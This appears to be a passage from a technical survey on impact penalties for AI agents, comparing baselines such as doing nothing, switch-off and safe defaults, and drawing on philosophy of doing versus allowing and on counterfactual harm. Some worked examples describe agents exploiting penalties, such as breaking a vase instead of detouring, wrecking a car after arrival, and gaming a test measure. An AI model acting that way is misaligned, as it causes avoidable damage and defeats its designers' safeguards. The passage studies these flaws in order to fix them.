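Armstrong and Levinstein want millions or billions of variables, so that an AI can't gain great power without disturbing some of them. But the largest change in any one cell's probability becomes a less sensitive measure as the number of cells grows. Twenty independent yes-or-no variables, each equally likely to go either way, give about a million cells, each with a probability of about one in a million. If the AI makes Alice's victory certain and leaves the other 19 variables alone, half the probabilities double and the other half fall to 0. No cell's probability changes by more than about one in a million, so the AI can rig the election with almost no penalty.

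Comparing each variable separately would give a difference of 0.5, and adding the differences over all cells would give 1. Armstrong and Levinstein say that "softer" versions of the maximum could also work.

### A thousand boards with the agent and a thousand without

Wainwright and Eckersley's SafeLife benchmark (2019) scores side effects on boards where a small change can spread unpredictably. It does this by comparing two distributions of simulated states. For the first, the simulator keeps running without the agent after the episode ends, and the benchmark samples 1,000 of the states that follow. For the second, the simulator starts from the original board with no agent and runs for the length of the episode, after which the benchmark samples another 1,000 states.

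For each type of cell, the benchmark calculates how often that type occupies each square in the two sets of states. It then measures the earth-mover distance, which is the least total work needed to rearrange one set of averages into the other. Moving an object by one square adds about 0.2 to the distance, moving it by five adds about 0.76, and creating or removing it adds 1. Two randomly changing regions with a similar density of life differ little by this measure, even if their boards never match. An agent can therefore disturb a pattern that will regrow with little effect on its score, but it is penalized for destroying a fragile one.

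A single long run can represent many possible runs only if the world is approximately ergodic, meaning that over time, one run visits each state about as often as many separate runs would. This assumption is reasonable in SafeLife, where patterns soon settle down, oscillate or regrow. It is much less reasonable for elections, because each one changes the conditions for the next.

The method also takes a lot of computation, since it needs a second simulation and 1,000 extra steps in each simulation. Even then, two runs without an agent differ by roughly 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells. This error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to 1% would take about 100,000 states. Wainwright and Eckersley use the measure only for testing, because an agent trained on it could learn to satisfy the test without avoiding side effects in general. They leave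 the choice of a baseline for training unsolved.

### Coarse features can still be chaotic

Lindner and colleagues reply to Armstrong and Levinstein that coarse-graining doesn't make the world less chaotic. Whether it rains in a city is a coarse feature, but it may still depend on small disturbances. An advanced AI might also benefit from changing its features to predict more accurately, and the designer would then no longer control how coarse they are.

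This gives the agent an incentive to do nothing. If every action leads to a large deviation, the agent acts only when the penalty weight is small, and a small weight may not prevent real damage. Suppose a delivery is worth 5 points and takes ten steps, each with a deviation of 1 because it changes the weather. The robot sets out only if the weight is below 0.5. At that weight, if breaking a vase adds a deviation of 1, it lowers the robot's score by less than half a point.

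The penalty can even encourage the damage. If going around the vase takes two extra steps, the detour adds a deviation of 2 and breaking the vase adds only 1, so the robot prefers to break the vase however heavily the penalty is weighted.

Lindner and colleagues distinguish typical actions, such as moving, from atypical ones, such as firing an onboard weapon. If only atypical actions have chaotic effects, the agent can avoid those actions and still do its work. They also don't think limited foresight is useful, since an agent has to predict the consequences of its actions to avoid side effects. They think the deviation measure should instead distinguish an ordinary change in the weather from a hurricane.

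The objection applies most directly to comparisons between individual states. If the robot can't predict how its steps will affect the weather, it assigns rain the same probability whether it moves or not, so comparing probabilities gives no penalty. But this protection weakens as the robot's forecasts improve.

### Estimating the baseline

In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model of each gridworld to find out what a no-op would do. They still couldn't test the stepwise baseline with rollouts in the shutdown gridworld, because their method of calculating rollouts assumed a deterministic world.

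In the 2020 experiments, the agents learned the effects of a no-op from experience. Wherever an agent had not yet tried one, Krakovna and colleagues assumed that the state would stay the same. The results were similar to those with an exact model, but this assumption brings back the error of the starting-state baseline wherever the agent lacks experience. Until it has tried waiting while the sushi is on the belt, it assumes the dish would stay in place. The agents trained for 50,000 episodes in most of these small worlds, whereas a household robot might never meet exactly the same state twice.

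More recent methods learn to predict what difference an action makes. *MAGIC* (2026), a method for teams of agents, trains a model of the environment, replaces one agent's action with several alternatives, and compares the predicted futures of that agent's teammates. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (Chen, Wang and Li, 2026) runs the same situation once for each possible first action, with the same random numbers and the same later actions. Anything the first action doesn't affect cancels out before the model learns from the results.

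They tested this on four simulated control tasks, to which they added 64 randomly changing quantities that no action affects. Their model ranked actions better than models trained to predict complete futures. The model compares each action with an average over the available actions, but a designer could subtract its prediction for a no-op instead. Training requires a simulator, a learned generative model or an environment that the designer can reset. The model also learns only the average difference, so an action that breaks the vase as often as it saves it would appear to have no effect.

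Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, come closer to a fixed seed without a simulator. They train a diffusion model, which generates images from random noise, to predict the next frame of the Chrome browser's dinosaur game. They run the model backwards on an observed frame to recover noise that would have produced it, then run it forwards with the same noise and a different action. The dinosaur jumps instead of standing, and the same obstacles keep coming. The error in the obstacles was 2.34, compared with 9.57 for an ordinary model that generated the next frame afresh.

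They use these predictions to help an agent learn which actions increase its reward, not to penalize side effects. Several causal models may fit the game equally well, but any of them will do for this purpose, because the choice doesn't bias learning on average. An impact penalty, however, does depend on the choice. In the walking robot example, the average change in the vase's value is 0 under all three causal models, but the average loss is 0 under the first, 0.1 under the second and 0.09 under the third.

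## Environments where doing nothing is unavailable or not neutral

In a gridworld, the designer writes a no-op action into the rules and can make sure that it is harmless. Outside a gridworld, this can fail in four ways:

- The agent has no action that amounts to doing nothing.
- The agent has such an action, but taking it sets off or permits a large change.
- The agent takes over a process that is already under way.
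- Every output influences the people who receive it, even an empty one.

A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another, though the problems are easy to confuse. For instance, if an agent drives a car, a baseline in which the car never left its parking space is harmless only if the car was parked when the agent took control.

### A sorter with two chutes

Suppose a machine's only two actions are to send an item left, which breaks vase A, or right, which breaks vase B. The deviation measure counts only losses, so the penalty is 1 for breaking a vase that would have been whole under the default.

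| Default | Penalty for going left | Penalty for going right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 1 |
| Right | 1 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Going left breaks vase A in every row, because the rows differ only in which default the designer chose.

More generally, let the default go left with probability $p$. Vase A then survives with probability $1-p$ and vase B with probability $p$. Going left reduces A's chance of survival to 0, and going right does the same to B's, so

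$$\text{penalty}(\text{left}) = 1-p \qquad \text{penalty}(\text{right}) = p$$

The two penalties always add up to 1. The designer can divide this total between the two actions but can't get rid of it.

We can't derive $p$ from the physics either. If we swap left with right and A with B, the description of the machine stays the same, so a rule based only on that description must treat both directions alike and set $p = 0.5$. The penalties are then equal and give the machine no reason to prefer either direction. Choosing any other value requires other information, such as which vase the owner would rather keep.

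Even the coin toss depends on how the actions are listed. Suppose the control panel has three buttons, "left slowly", "left quickly" and "right", and the default presses one at random. The default then goes left two times in three, so the penalty for breaking vase A falls to 1/3 and the penalty for breaking vase B rises to 2/3. The reference assistant that acted at random in the bystander experiments depends on its list of actions in the same way.

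The designer could define the no-op as leaving the sorting gate where it is, but the item would still break whichever vase the gate pointed to. The default for each item would also depend on where the machine had sent the previous one.

The switch-off baseline avoids this difficulty because it doesn't use the machine's actions. If items would have piled up harmlessly without the machine, both vases would have stayed whole, so the penalty is 1 in either direction. Equal penalties don't help the machine choose a direction, but they do reflect that it breaks a vase.

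### Coffee on a winding road

For an agent driving a car, the obvious way to do nothing is to let go of the controls. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that doing this at any point on a winding road leads to a crash. An agent compared with that default would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Naiff and Goel extend the point to any multi-step task where a sudden interruption does harm.

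Suppose the agent takes a bend too fast and spills a cup of coffee. The coffee is worth 1 in the cup and 0 on the floor, and only losses count.

| Default | What happens to the car | What happens to the coffee | Penalty for the spill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the controls | Crashes | Spills | 0 |
| Follow the road | Stays on the road | Stays in the cup | 1 |
| Never deployed, and a person drives | Stays on the road | Stays in the cup | 1 |
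| Never deployed, and nobody drives | Stays parked | Stays in the cup | 1 |

Following the road seems the best of these defaults for judging the spill, although Krakovna and colleagues note that such a default is hard to define independently of the task. The never-deployed default also penalizes the spill, but the reason depends on what would have happened without the agent. If a person would have driven, the penalty depends on how well they drive. For a driver who spills the coffee on one trip in five, the average penalty would be 0.8. If the car would have stayed parked, the spill gets the full penalty, but a broad enough measure would also count the whole journey as a deviation.

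The penalty of 0 in the first row assumes that the two states are compared after the crash. If a time step lasts a tenth of a second, a single no-op will rarely crash the car, so comparing the states immediately afterwards would give the full penalty for the spill. However, that comparison would miss most delayed effects.

Averaged inaction rollouts fall in between. After the spill, the coffee's value is 0 at every later step. Under the default, it is 1 until the car crashes. If the crash is $n$ steps away and the discount factor is 0.9, the penalty is

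$$0.1 \times (1 + 0.9 + \dots + 0.9^{n-1}) = 1 - 0.9^n$$

The penalty is about 0.88 when the crash is 20 steps away, 0.41 when it is five steps away and 0.1 when it is one step away, so the agent is penalized least for carelessness on the most dangerous bends. The same goes for scraping a door or hurting a passenger, if the crash would have done at least as much damage.

The release-the-controls default also gives odd results when we apply it to other people. In a forum discussion of impact measures, one participant considered the impact that other drivers have on somebody in traffic. If the default is that those drivers fall unconscious, there would be many accidents and a huge traffic jam, so by staying awake they would all count as having an enormous impact on everyone around them.

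Another participant replied that the default could be that the other drivers never left their garages. The roads would then always be empty, so each driver's inability to race along them would count as an impact of everybody else's driving. Suppose a journey takes 30 minutes in ordinary traffic, 20 minutes on empty roads and three hours behind a series of crashes. The other drivers shorten the journey by two and a half hours compared with the default where they are unconscious, but lengthen it by ten minutes compared with the default where they stay at home. Neither result fits the ordinary view that people driving normally have little effect on each other, so the first participant preferred to compare drivers with what others expect of them.

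### Taking over a moving car

If the agent starts with a parked car, the initial inaction baseline is harmless because the car stays parked. Lindner and colleagues point out that this no longer works if the agent takes over from a human while the car is moving. The baseline then starts with a moving car, and doing nothing probably ends in a crash.

Suppose the agent takes over on a motorway and drives for another hour. In the initial baseline, the car crashes soon after the agent takes over and is a wreck for the rest of that hour. A measure that counts only losses therefore gives the agent almost no penalty for damaging the car or anything in it. A measure that counts all changes penalizes the agent at every step for having a car that still works. If the agent's only reward comes on arrival, it can reduce its later penalties by wrecking the car once it has arrived, just as the gridworld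 agent put the rescued vase back on the belt.

The stepwise baseline doesn't help, because it compares each action with letting go of the wheel at that moment. The switch-off baseline might help if the person would have kept driving. But a person who bought the car to sleep on the motorway might have taken a train instead, leaving no moving car to compare with.

Lindner and colleagues regard safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem that researchers must solve before using impact penalties in such applications. The difficulty also arises outside vehicles, for example when an agent takes over the settings of a hospital ventilator. The patient's condition already depends on somebody adjusting those settings, so leaving them alone may be harmless for a minute but fatal if it continues overnight.

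### Keeping still

For a hovering drone, "doing nothing" could mean staying in place, which takes constant small corrections, or switching off the motors, which makes the drone fall. Krakovna and colleagues define a no-op that has the same effect as switching off the agent for one step. For the drone, this could mean either option, depending on whether the software that keeps the drone level counts as part of the agent.

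Bennett (1980), in *Morality and Consequences*, argues against equating inaction with bodily stillness, which may look like the more natural default. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham had defined negative acts as those that consist in "keeping at rest". Bennett calls this account disastrous because it puts a person who does not act in the same class as corpses, fence posts and pebbles. He adds that Bentham himself counted failing to pay a debt as a negative act, without asking whether the debtor stood still when the payment was due.

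In *Negation and Abstention*, Jonathan Bennett tries to explain the difference between making something happen and allowing it to happen. He uses one case to separate this from the difference between moving and keeping still. A man called Henry is in a sealed room with fine metallic dust in the air. If he keeps perfectly still for two minutes, some of the dust settles and closes a tiny electric circuit, which leads to some notable result. If he moves at all, the circuit stays open.

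The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives Warren Quinn's version, in which the circuit sets off an explosion that kills a man called Bill if Henry keeps still. If keeping still is the default, Bill's death is part of the baseline, so Henry gets no penalty for it. A measure that penalizes every change from the baseline would even penalize him for saving Bill by moving.

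Most people would say that Henry merely allows Bill to die, so the stillness default agrees with common judgement here. It disagrees in another of Bennett's cases, where a man finds himself sitting on a woman's chest and she will suffocate unless he moves. He seems to kill her by keeping still, but the stillness default would not penalise him, or a robot in his position, because she also dies in the baseline.

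### Counting the other ways to move

Bennett's own criterion considers every way the agent could have moved at the time, including keeping still, rather than selecting a single action as the default. The agent made the result happen if nearly all of these movements would have avoided it, and allowed the result if nearly all would have led to it.

He illustrates this with a vehicle on a slope above a cliff. In one story, somebody pushes the stationary vehicle. Very few of the person's possible movements would have started it rolling, so the person made it fall. In another, the vehicle is already rolling, and the person could put a rock in its path but doesn't. Only a few kinds of push or kick would have got the rock there in time, so the person allowed the vehicle to fall.

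Write $M$ for the set of possible movements, $M_U$ for those that lead to the result $U$, and $\mu$ for the size of a set. The criterion depends on the share

$$q = \frac{\mu(M_U)}{\mu(M)}$$

A share $q$ close to 0 means that the agent made the outcome happen, and a share close to 1 means that the agent allowed it. Bennett says the criterion doesn't classify a case if neither group is much larger than the other. The sorter is such a case. One of its two actions breaks vase A and the other breaks vase B, so $q$ is 1/2 for each vase.

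This is closely related to a default that moves at random. If such a default leads to the harm with probability $q$, an agent that chooses a harmful movement gets a penalty of $1-q$ under a measure of losses. The table uses invented counts and assumes 1,000 equal-sized groups of movements.

| What the agent does | Harmful movements | Bennett's criterion | Penalty, random default | Penalty, stillness default |
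|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the vehicle | 5 | makes it happen | 0.995 | 1 |
| Leaves the rock where it is | 970 | allows it | 0.03 | 0 |
| Keeps still while the dust settles | 1 | makes it happen | 0.999 | 0 |
| Keeps still on somebody's chest | 1 | makes it happen | 0.999 | 0 |
| Waves an arm at a motion detector | 999 | allows it | 0.001 | 1 |

The last row describes another of Quinn's cases, in which any movement sets off the explosion that kills Bill. Someone who waves an arm surely kills him. But under the random default, an agent that does this gets almost no penalty, because nearly every other action would have killed Bill too.

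### Objections to the criterion

Quinn compared the dust case with the motion detector case. If Henry needs to keep still in the dusty room to save five other people, doing so seems permissible even though Bill will die. But it seems wrong for Henry to wave an arm at the motion detector to save five people. Bennett's criterion classifies the two cases the opposite way, counting keeping still as making the death happen and waving as allowing it.

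Bennett replies that situations in which only perfect stillness leads to an important result are rare. Keeping still is usually one of many ways of moving that would lead to the same result, so people wrongly infer that it can only ever allow something. He asks us to imagine that Henry wants the circuit to close but finds it almost impossible to keep still, and sweats and strains to do so. If Henry succeeds, it does feel as if he made the circuit close.

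This reply draws on a different test, which Bennett develops from the work of Alan Donagan. The test compares what happened with what would have happened if the person's agency had not been at work, for instance if they had been asleep. If Henry is relaxed, he would have stayed still anyway, so he allows the circuit to close. If he has a terrible itch, he would have moved, so he makes the circuit close by resisting the itch. A no-op baseline has the same form, because it also compares everything with one chosen course of events. The forum example of unconscious drivers applies the test to a whole road.

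The answer can then depend on what the agent's body happens to do involuntarily. Bennett describes a man who feels a muscle spasm coming on that will push the vehicle towards the cliff. He could suppress the spasm but chooses not to. On Donagan's test, he only allows the vehicle to roll, since it would have rolled if he had been asleep. By the same test, a robot whose arm jerks whenever its controller cuts out would get no penalty for hitting somebody with that jerk.

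Bennett concludes that both tests capture part of the ordinary distinction, and that people apply it most comfortably when the tests agree. The six-square room with the vase is an easy case partly because the tests agree there. The vase stays whole if the robot keeps still or is off, and four of the robot's five possible first actions also leave it whole.

Frances Howard-Snyder devised a case that raises a second objection to Bennett's criterion. An assassin called Sassan shoots Victor while another assassin, Baxter, stands ready to shoot if Sassan hesitates. Nearly everything Sassan could have done would have ended in Victor's death, so the criterion implies that Sassan only allowed the death. Bennett answered that most of Sassan's alternatives would have made Victor die a little later. But Howard-Snyder showed that the case can be set up so that Baxter's bullet would have killed Victor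 at exactly the same moment.

Defaults that remove the agent have the same weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Howard-Snyder's example of a torturer whose colleague would have taken his place if he had stayed home with a sore throat. He still tortured his victim, although the victim would have suffered just as much without him.

Fiona Woollard has suggested a repair, outlined in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. One asks whether the relevant fact about the agent's behaviour would still have been true if the agent had moved in most of the other ways available, rather than whether most movements would have led to the death. Here the relevant fact is that Sassan shot Victor, and few of Sassan's possible movements would have made that true. This gives the right answer, but somebody has to identify the relevant fact. *Most Ways I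 could Move* relies on our intuitive ability to do that, which a designer can't simply build into a penalty.

The criterion also needs a way to measure the size of a group of movements. Counting them doesn't work, because there are infinitely many ways to walk north and infinitely many ways not to. Bennett treats two groups as the same size if their descriptions are equally specific, but he admits that some comparisons have no definite answer, such as between a precise description of one hand's movement and a vague description of the whole body's. Woollard argues that this method can rank the same group as both smaller and larger than another, and proposes a mathematical measure to replace it.

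Pruss (2020), in *Bennett's positive and negative instrumentality*, shows that measuring by volume can give strange results. His example is moving at more than half one's top speed, which sounds like a positive thing to do. If one could move in any direction in three dimensions, the possible velocities would fill a ball whose radius is the top speed. Velocities below half the top speed fill only an eighth of that ball, so most possible velocities are fast, and moving fast counts as negative. Measuring by speed alone would split the possibilities evenly.

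The problem is worse for an agent with few options. Woollard describes an almost completely paralysed man who can make only three movements. He can leave his finger where it is, press it down, or press it further down, and either press calls a nurse. Since two of the three movements call her, Bennett's criterion seems to count calling her as an omission. The sorter's extra button raises the same problem. Woollard suggests looking more closely at what makes a movement possible, but a machine's designer decides which movements are possible for it.

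### An empty message

Counting bodily movements doesn't help identify inaction in an agent whose only actions are messages. Naiff and Goel give an empty string, a text with no characters, as an example of an output we would consider doing nothing. This choice is reasonable if nobody is waiting for an answer. For example, an assistant that adds nothing to a document nobody asked it to edit leaves the document and its readers as they were.

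If people do expect a message, its absence tells them something. Suppose an agent monitors a building for gas leaks. There is a leak on 1% of days. The agent detects 90% of leaks and never raises a false alarm. On a day without an alert, the probability of a leak is

$$P(\text{leak} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.1}{0.01 \times 0.1 + 0.99} \approx 0.001$$

so the residents can reasonably treat the building as ten times safer than average. Now suppose the agent follows a no-op policy and never sends anything. If the residents don't know this, they still take the silence as reassurance, although the true probability of a leak is 1%. If they know that the agent is off, they have no such reassurance and may check the pipes themselves. The empty output is the same in both cases, but its effect depends on what the residents believe about the agent's policy.

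Silence can also be the only output that leads to a particular result, as stillness is in the dusty room. Suppose an assistant sends an elderly man's daughter a message every morning, and she drives to his house if none arrives. Any message would keep her at home. By Bennett's criterion, an assistant that stays silent makes her drive there.

### Refusals and ended sessions

A language-model assistant can also refuse a request or end the session. A refusal is still a message, and what it reveals depends on when the assistant refuses. Suppose a company's assistant, when asked whether a merger is planned, says "no" if none is and refuses to comment if one is. Anybody who knows this can read the refusal as a "yes". To reveal nothing, the assistant would have to refuse in both cases. Whether a refusal is neutral therefore depends on the assistant's whole policy and can't be judged from the wording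 of a single reply.

Whether the default is silence, refusal or ending the session can determine whether a bad answer gets a penalty. Suppose someone asks an assistant whether two medicines are safe to take together, and they aren't. The assistant gives a vague answer, and the person then has a 25% chance of taking both. The penalty is how much the answer raises the chance of harm above its level under the default. All the probabilities, here and in the table, are invented.

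| Default | Chance that the person takes both | Penalty for the vague answer |
|---|---|---|
| Empty message | 0.30 | 0 |
| Ended session | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Refusal | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| No assistant, so the person asks a pharmacist | 0.02 | 0.23 |

An empty message does the most harm here because the person takes the lack of a warning as permission. The vague answer then gets no penalty, for the same reason that the spilled coffee got none. The differences would shrink if the person could easily ask somebody else, and the ranking might change for a different question.

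Ending a session also has effects that a single refusal doesn't. The person may lose the conversation so far, and an agent in the middle of a task may leave it half done. Suppose an agent moving a company's records has deleted the old copies but not yet saved the new ones. Ending the session at that point would lose the records. A stepwise default that ends the session would therefore include the loss, so the agent would get no penalty for stopping there. Adding rollouts would not give it a reason to finish the job, just as rollouts gave the agent on its way to the store no reason to close the door.

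Silence is easier to define if the comparison covers only parts of a computer system, such as the ledgers and databases that the actuarial runtime in the previous section designates. A ledger usually stays as it is if the agent sends it no instruction. But some systems act unless somebody objects. If a payment goes out at five o'clock unless the agent cancels it, a no-op may be neutral at noon but not at one minute to five, when it lets the payment through.

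### A recommendation slot

A recommender system chooses what people see on a website or in an app, and even a blank output may not be neutral. Suppose a video site has one recommendation slot and 100 visitors. If the system recommends video A, 40 visitors watch A and 5 watch B. If it recommends B, 5 watch A and 40 watch B. If it leaves the slot blank, 10 watch each. The penalty is the total change in the two audiences.

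| Default | Penalty for recommending A | Penalty for recommending B | Penalty for a blank slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 70 | 35 |
| B | 70 | 0 | 35 |
| Blank slot | 35 | 35 | 0 |

Leaving the slot blank treats the two videos equally, while recommending either one does not. But it also reduces the number of views from 45 to 20. If the site has recommended A for a year and its makers have hired staff because of that audience, a blank slot takes away three quarters of their viewers. The system then has the same difficulty as the agent in the moving car, because people's plans already depend on what it has been doing.

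The designer can't avoid the choice by listing every video either, because some video has to come first and visitors are more likely to notice it. Listing the newest first doesn't require judging any particular video, but it favours people who post often and encourages others to do the same. A random order avoids that incentive, although somebody who uploads the same video ten times gets ten chances to appear at the top.

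## Whether the default is what would happen or what ought to happen

A designer could choose the default ranking of the videos to be the order the site would normally show or the order that seems fairest. Researchers disagree about which kind of default a baseline should use. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues wrote that the baseline policy represents what happens by default, and that it doesn't need to be safe or achieve anything useful. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues wrote that it should represent a safe policy, under which the AI system harms neither its environment nor itself.

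A default is descriptive if it represents what would happen, and normative if it represents what ought to happen. For a cleaning robot, standing still fits both descriptions. For an agent driving a car, letting go of the wheel may be what happens by default, but it isn't safe. Using it as the default also excuses the agent for spilling a passenger's coffee, since the coffee would spill in a crash too. A safe default is partly normative, because somebody has to judge which results are acceptable.

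### The case for allowing a bad default

Krakovna and colleagues' reasoning amounts to a short argument:

1. The agent doesn't cause the outcomes that the default would have brought about.
2. Only outcomes that the agent causes count as its side effects.
3. So if the default would have had a bad outcome, that outcome is not a side effect of the agent's actions, and the agent should get no penalty for it.

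This gives the right result when a human eats the sushi or a visitor knocks over a vase, but a safe default can give the wrong one. If the designer chooses a default under which the robot guards the vase from visitors, the vase stays whole in the baseline. The robot then gets a penalty if it lets a visitor break the vase, and it can avoid the penalty by holding the visitor back.

Lindner and colleagues ask only for a policy that does no harm, not one that prevents all harm. But to check that a policy does no harm, the designer must already know which bad results count as caused by the agent, which is what the baseline was supposed to determine. In a familiar domain, experts may be able to write a policy they know is safe, but Lindner and colleagues warn that this can take a lot of time and isn't always feasible.

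Allowing a bad default also has a drawback. In a deterministic world, no policy gets more of Krakovna and colleagues' filtered reward than the default does, so if the default crashes the car, crashing it is optimal for an agent with no other reward. If $x_0$ in their two-state example were a moving car, $x_1$ were a wreck, and the default were to let go of the wheel, the filtered reward would slightly discourage steering, and only the reward for the task would give the agent a reason to steer.

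### Causing what would have happened anyway

The claim that the agent doesn't cause default outcomes can be true or false, depending on when the default begins. In the open door example, the vase breaks by default once the door is open, but the agent opened the door, so the claim is false for the stepwise baseline. It is true in this example for the initial baseline, under which the door stays shut.

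It can also be false for the initial baseline if someone else would have caused the same outcome, as with the torturer whose colleague would have taken his place. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause produces a result before another can.

The claim is also doubtful when an agent takes responsibility for something and then lets it fail. Suppose a gardener waters the tomatoes in one greenhouse and, on cold nights, turns on the heater for the orchids in another. An agent takes over both jobs, but its reward covers only the tomatoes. On the first cold night, it leaves the heater off and the orchids die. The table gives the penalty if the orchids are worth 1 alive and 0 dead.

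| Default | What happens to the orchids | Penalty for leaving the heater off |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes over and then does nothing | Die | 0 |
| The agent never takes over, and the gardener carries on | Live | 1 |
| The agent never takes over, and nobody does the job | Die | 0 |
| The agent does the job it accepted | Live | 1 |

A descriptive default penalizes the agent for failing to turn on the heater if the default starts before the agent takes over and the gardener would have carried on. If the gardener was about to retire and nobody else would have turned on the heater, the orchids would have died without the agent too. In that case, only a default that includes the agent's duty produces a penalty.

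If the designer remembered the orchids, it is reasonable to treat this as a failure at the task and leave it to the task reward. But designers want a general penalty because they forget things, and here the designer forgot part of the job.

By definition, only what an agent causes counts as its side effect, but doing nothing can also be a cause. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a standard definition of causation that allows this, and gives the example of someone who promises to water a neighbour's plants and doesn't. By that definition, the agent that left the heater off caused the orchids' death, even though its behaviour exactly matched the inaction default.

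A defender of the argument could answer that "cause" here just means making a difference compared with the default. It is then true by definition that the agent can't cause a default outcome. But the argument no longer gives a reason to accept a bad default, because someone who prefers a different default will disagree about what the agent caused.

### Harm as being worse off than otherwise

The same choice appears in definitions of harm. According to the counterfactual comparative account, an act harms a person if that person would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe this as the most widely accepted definition and turn it into a formula. They compare the act with a default action, which doesn't have to be doing nothing. Leaving out background facts such as the patient's medical history, the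 harm is

$$h(a, y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, y)\, \max\big(0,\; U(\bar a, y^*) - U(a, y)\big)$$

Here $a$ is the action taken, $y$ is its outcome and $\bar a$ is the default action. The probability is the chance that the default would have led to outcome $y^*$ in this particular case, given what actually happened. $U$ is the person's utility, or how well off they are. Like relative reachability, the formula counts only losses, but it counts losses in a person's well-being rather than in the agent's options.

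In their main example, half of the patients with a deadly disease recover without treatment. A mild drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A strong drug cures 80% and kills the other 20%, who are allergic to it. Both drugs therefore have a survival rate of 80%:

$$0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8 \qquad 1 - 0.2 = 0.8$$

Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, with no treatment as the default. The mild drug causes no harm, because nobody who dies after taking it would have survived without it. The strong drug kills the allergic 20%, half of whom would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. But it also saves 40% of all patients from dying, compared with 30% for the mild drug. This extra benefit cancels the harm, so the two drugs have equal survival rates.

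The result changes with the default. Richens and colleagues assume that the ability to recover unaided, resistance to the mild drug and allergy to the strong drug are independent, which gives the following expected harms.

| Action | Default: no treatment | Default: mild drug | Default: strong drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Mild drug | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Strong drug | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 |

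If the strong drug is the default, it causes no harm, and the mild drug becomes harmful because 16% of patients would die on it but survive on the strong one.

Richens and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default. They treat it as part of the question, just as a medical researcher has to choose whether to compare a drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. But they suggest defaults for particular cases. Suppose a passer-by with no duty of care leaves a patient untreated, and the patient dies. The default is no treatment, so the harm is 0. If a doctor does the same thing but had a duty to give the mild drug, the default is the mild drug. It would have saved this patient with probability 0.6, so the harm is 0.6.

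### An agent that avoids harm

To make an agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract a multiple of the harm from the person's utility, much as an impact penalty subtracts a multiple of the deviation:

$$V = U - \lambda h$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the agent avoids harm. An agent that maximises the expected value of $V$ never chooses an action if another is less harmful and at least as good on average. Richens and colleagues prove this for any default, so a designer can't use the proof to choose one. With $\lambda = 1$, the mild drug scores 0.8 and the strong drug 0.7 if the default is no treatment, but the mild drug scores 0.64 and the strong drug 0.8 if the default is the strong drug. The agent prescribes the mild drug in the first case and the strong drug in the second, and both choices satisfy the theorem.

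Another of their examples shows why a descriptive default is useful. An AI assistant manages an investment for Alice. It can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant that dislikes variation in returns never makes the trade, however strong its dislike. It scales or cancels the investment instead, because it treats ordinary market losses as if it had caused them. An assistant that avoids harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, gets no penalty for losses Alice would have suffered anyway. It makes the trade if it gives harm enough weight.

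They also applied the method to a model of how patients respond to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, with a dose of zero as the default. Lowering the dose from the most effective level could reduce the expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the benefit. These figures come from a model fitted to earlier trials, so they show a possible trade-off, not a result observed in patients.

### Individual harm and average harm

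The strong drug's harm of 0.1 doesn't follow from the survival rates alone. As with the walking robot, several causal models fit the same records. Here the harm could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, depending on how many of the allergic patients would have recovered untreated.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, doubt that doctors should use this concept of harm. They discuss other researchers' proposals, not the two 2022 definitions, but their objection applies to any comparison with what would have happened to an individual patient. They note that when a treatment only risks harm, medical ethics judges a doctor by a standard of due care. A doctor can meet that standard with a treatment that leaves some patients worse off than they would otherwise have been. The standard is a normative default, although it may permit several treatments.

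They also describe a notion of harm based on averages. A treatment harms a patient if, given what the doctor knows about that patient, its expected result is worse than the expected result without it. The strong drug isn't harmful by this measure because it raises the chance of survival from 50% to 80%. The mild drug also scores the same as the strong one.

Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl objected that averages can miss harm that an analysis of individuals would detect. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) replied in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* by reworking Mueller and Pearl's invented data on a treatment for a deadly disease. The treatment lowers men's risk of death by 28 percentage points overall but raises it by 70 points among men who would not have chosen it. Averages therefore do reveal the harm once the analyst divides the men by what they would have chosen.

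Sarvet and Stensrud prove that, in general, both analyses detect harm in exactly the same cases if they use the same data. The proof concerns whether the data establish any harm, not how much. Both analyses still need a default, since they compare the treatment with going without it.

### A default level of well-being

Beckers and colleagues use a default utility instead of a default action. This is a level of well-being, and a person whose outcome is at or above it has not suffered harm. An action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

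- The person's outcome is worth less than the default utility.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

They call the harm strict if, in addition, the alternative would not have left the person even worse off.

Both teams discuss cases about golf clubs. Suppose having clubs is worth 1 to Bob and having none is worth 0.

| What Alice does | Default action | Harm compared with the default action | Default utility | Harm by the default utility |
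|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps her own clubs instead of giving them to Bob | Keep them | 0 | 0 | No |
| As a shop clerk, keeps clubs that Bob has paid for | Hand them over | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Steals Bob's clubs just before Eve would have | Leave them alone | 0 or 1 | 1 | Yes |

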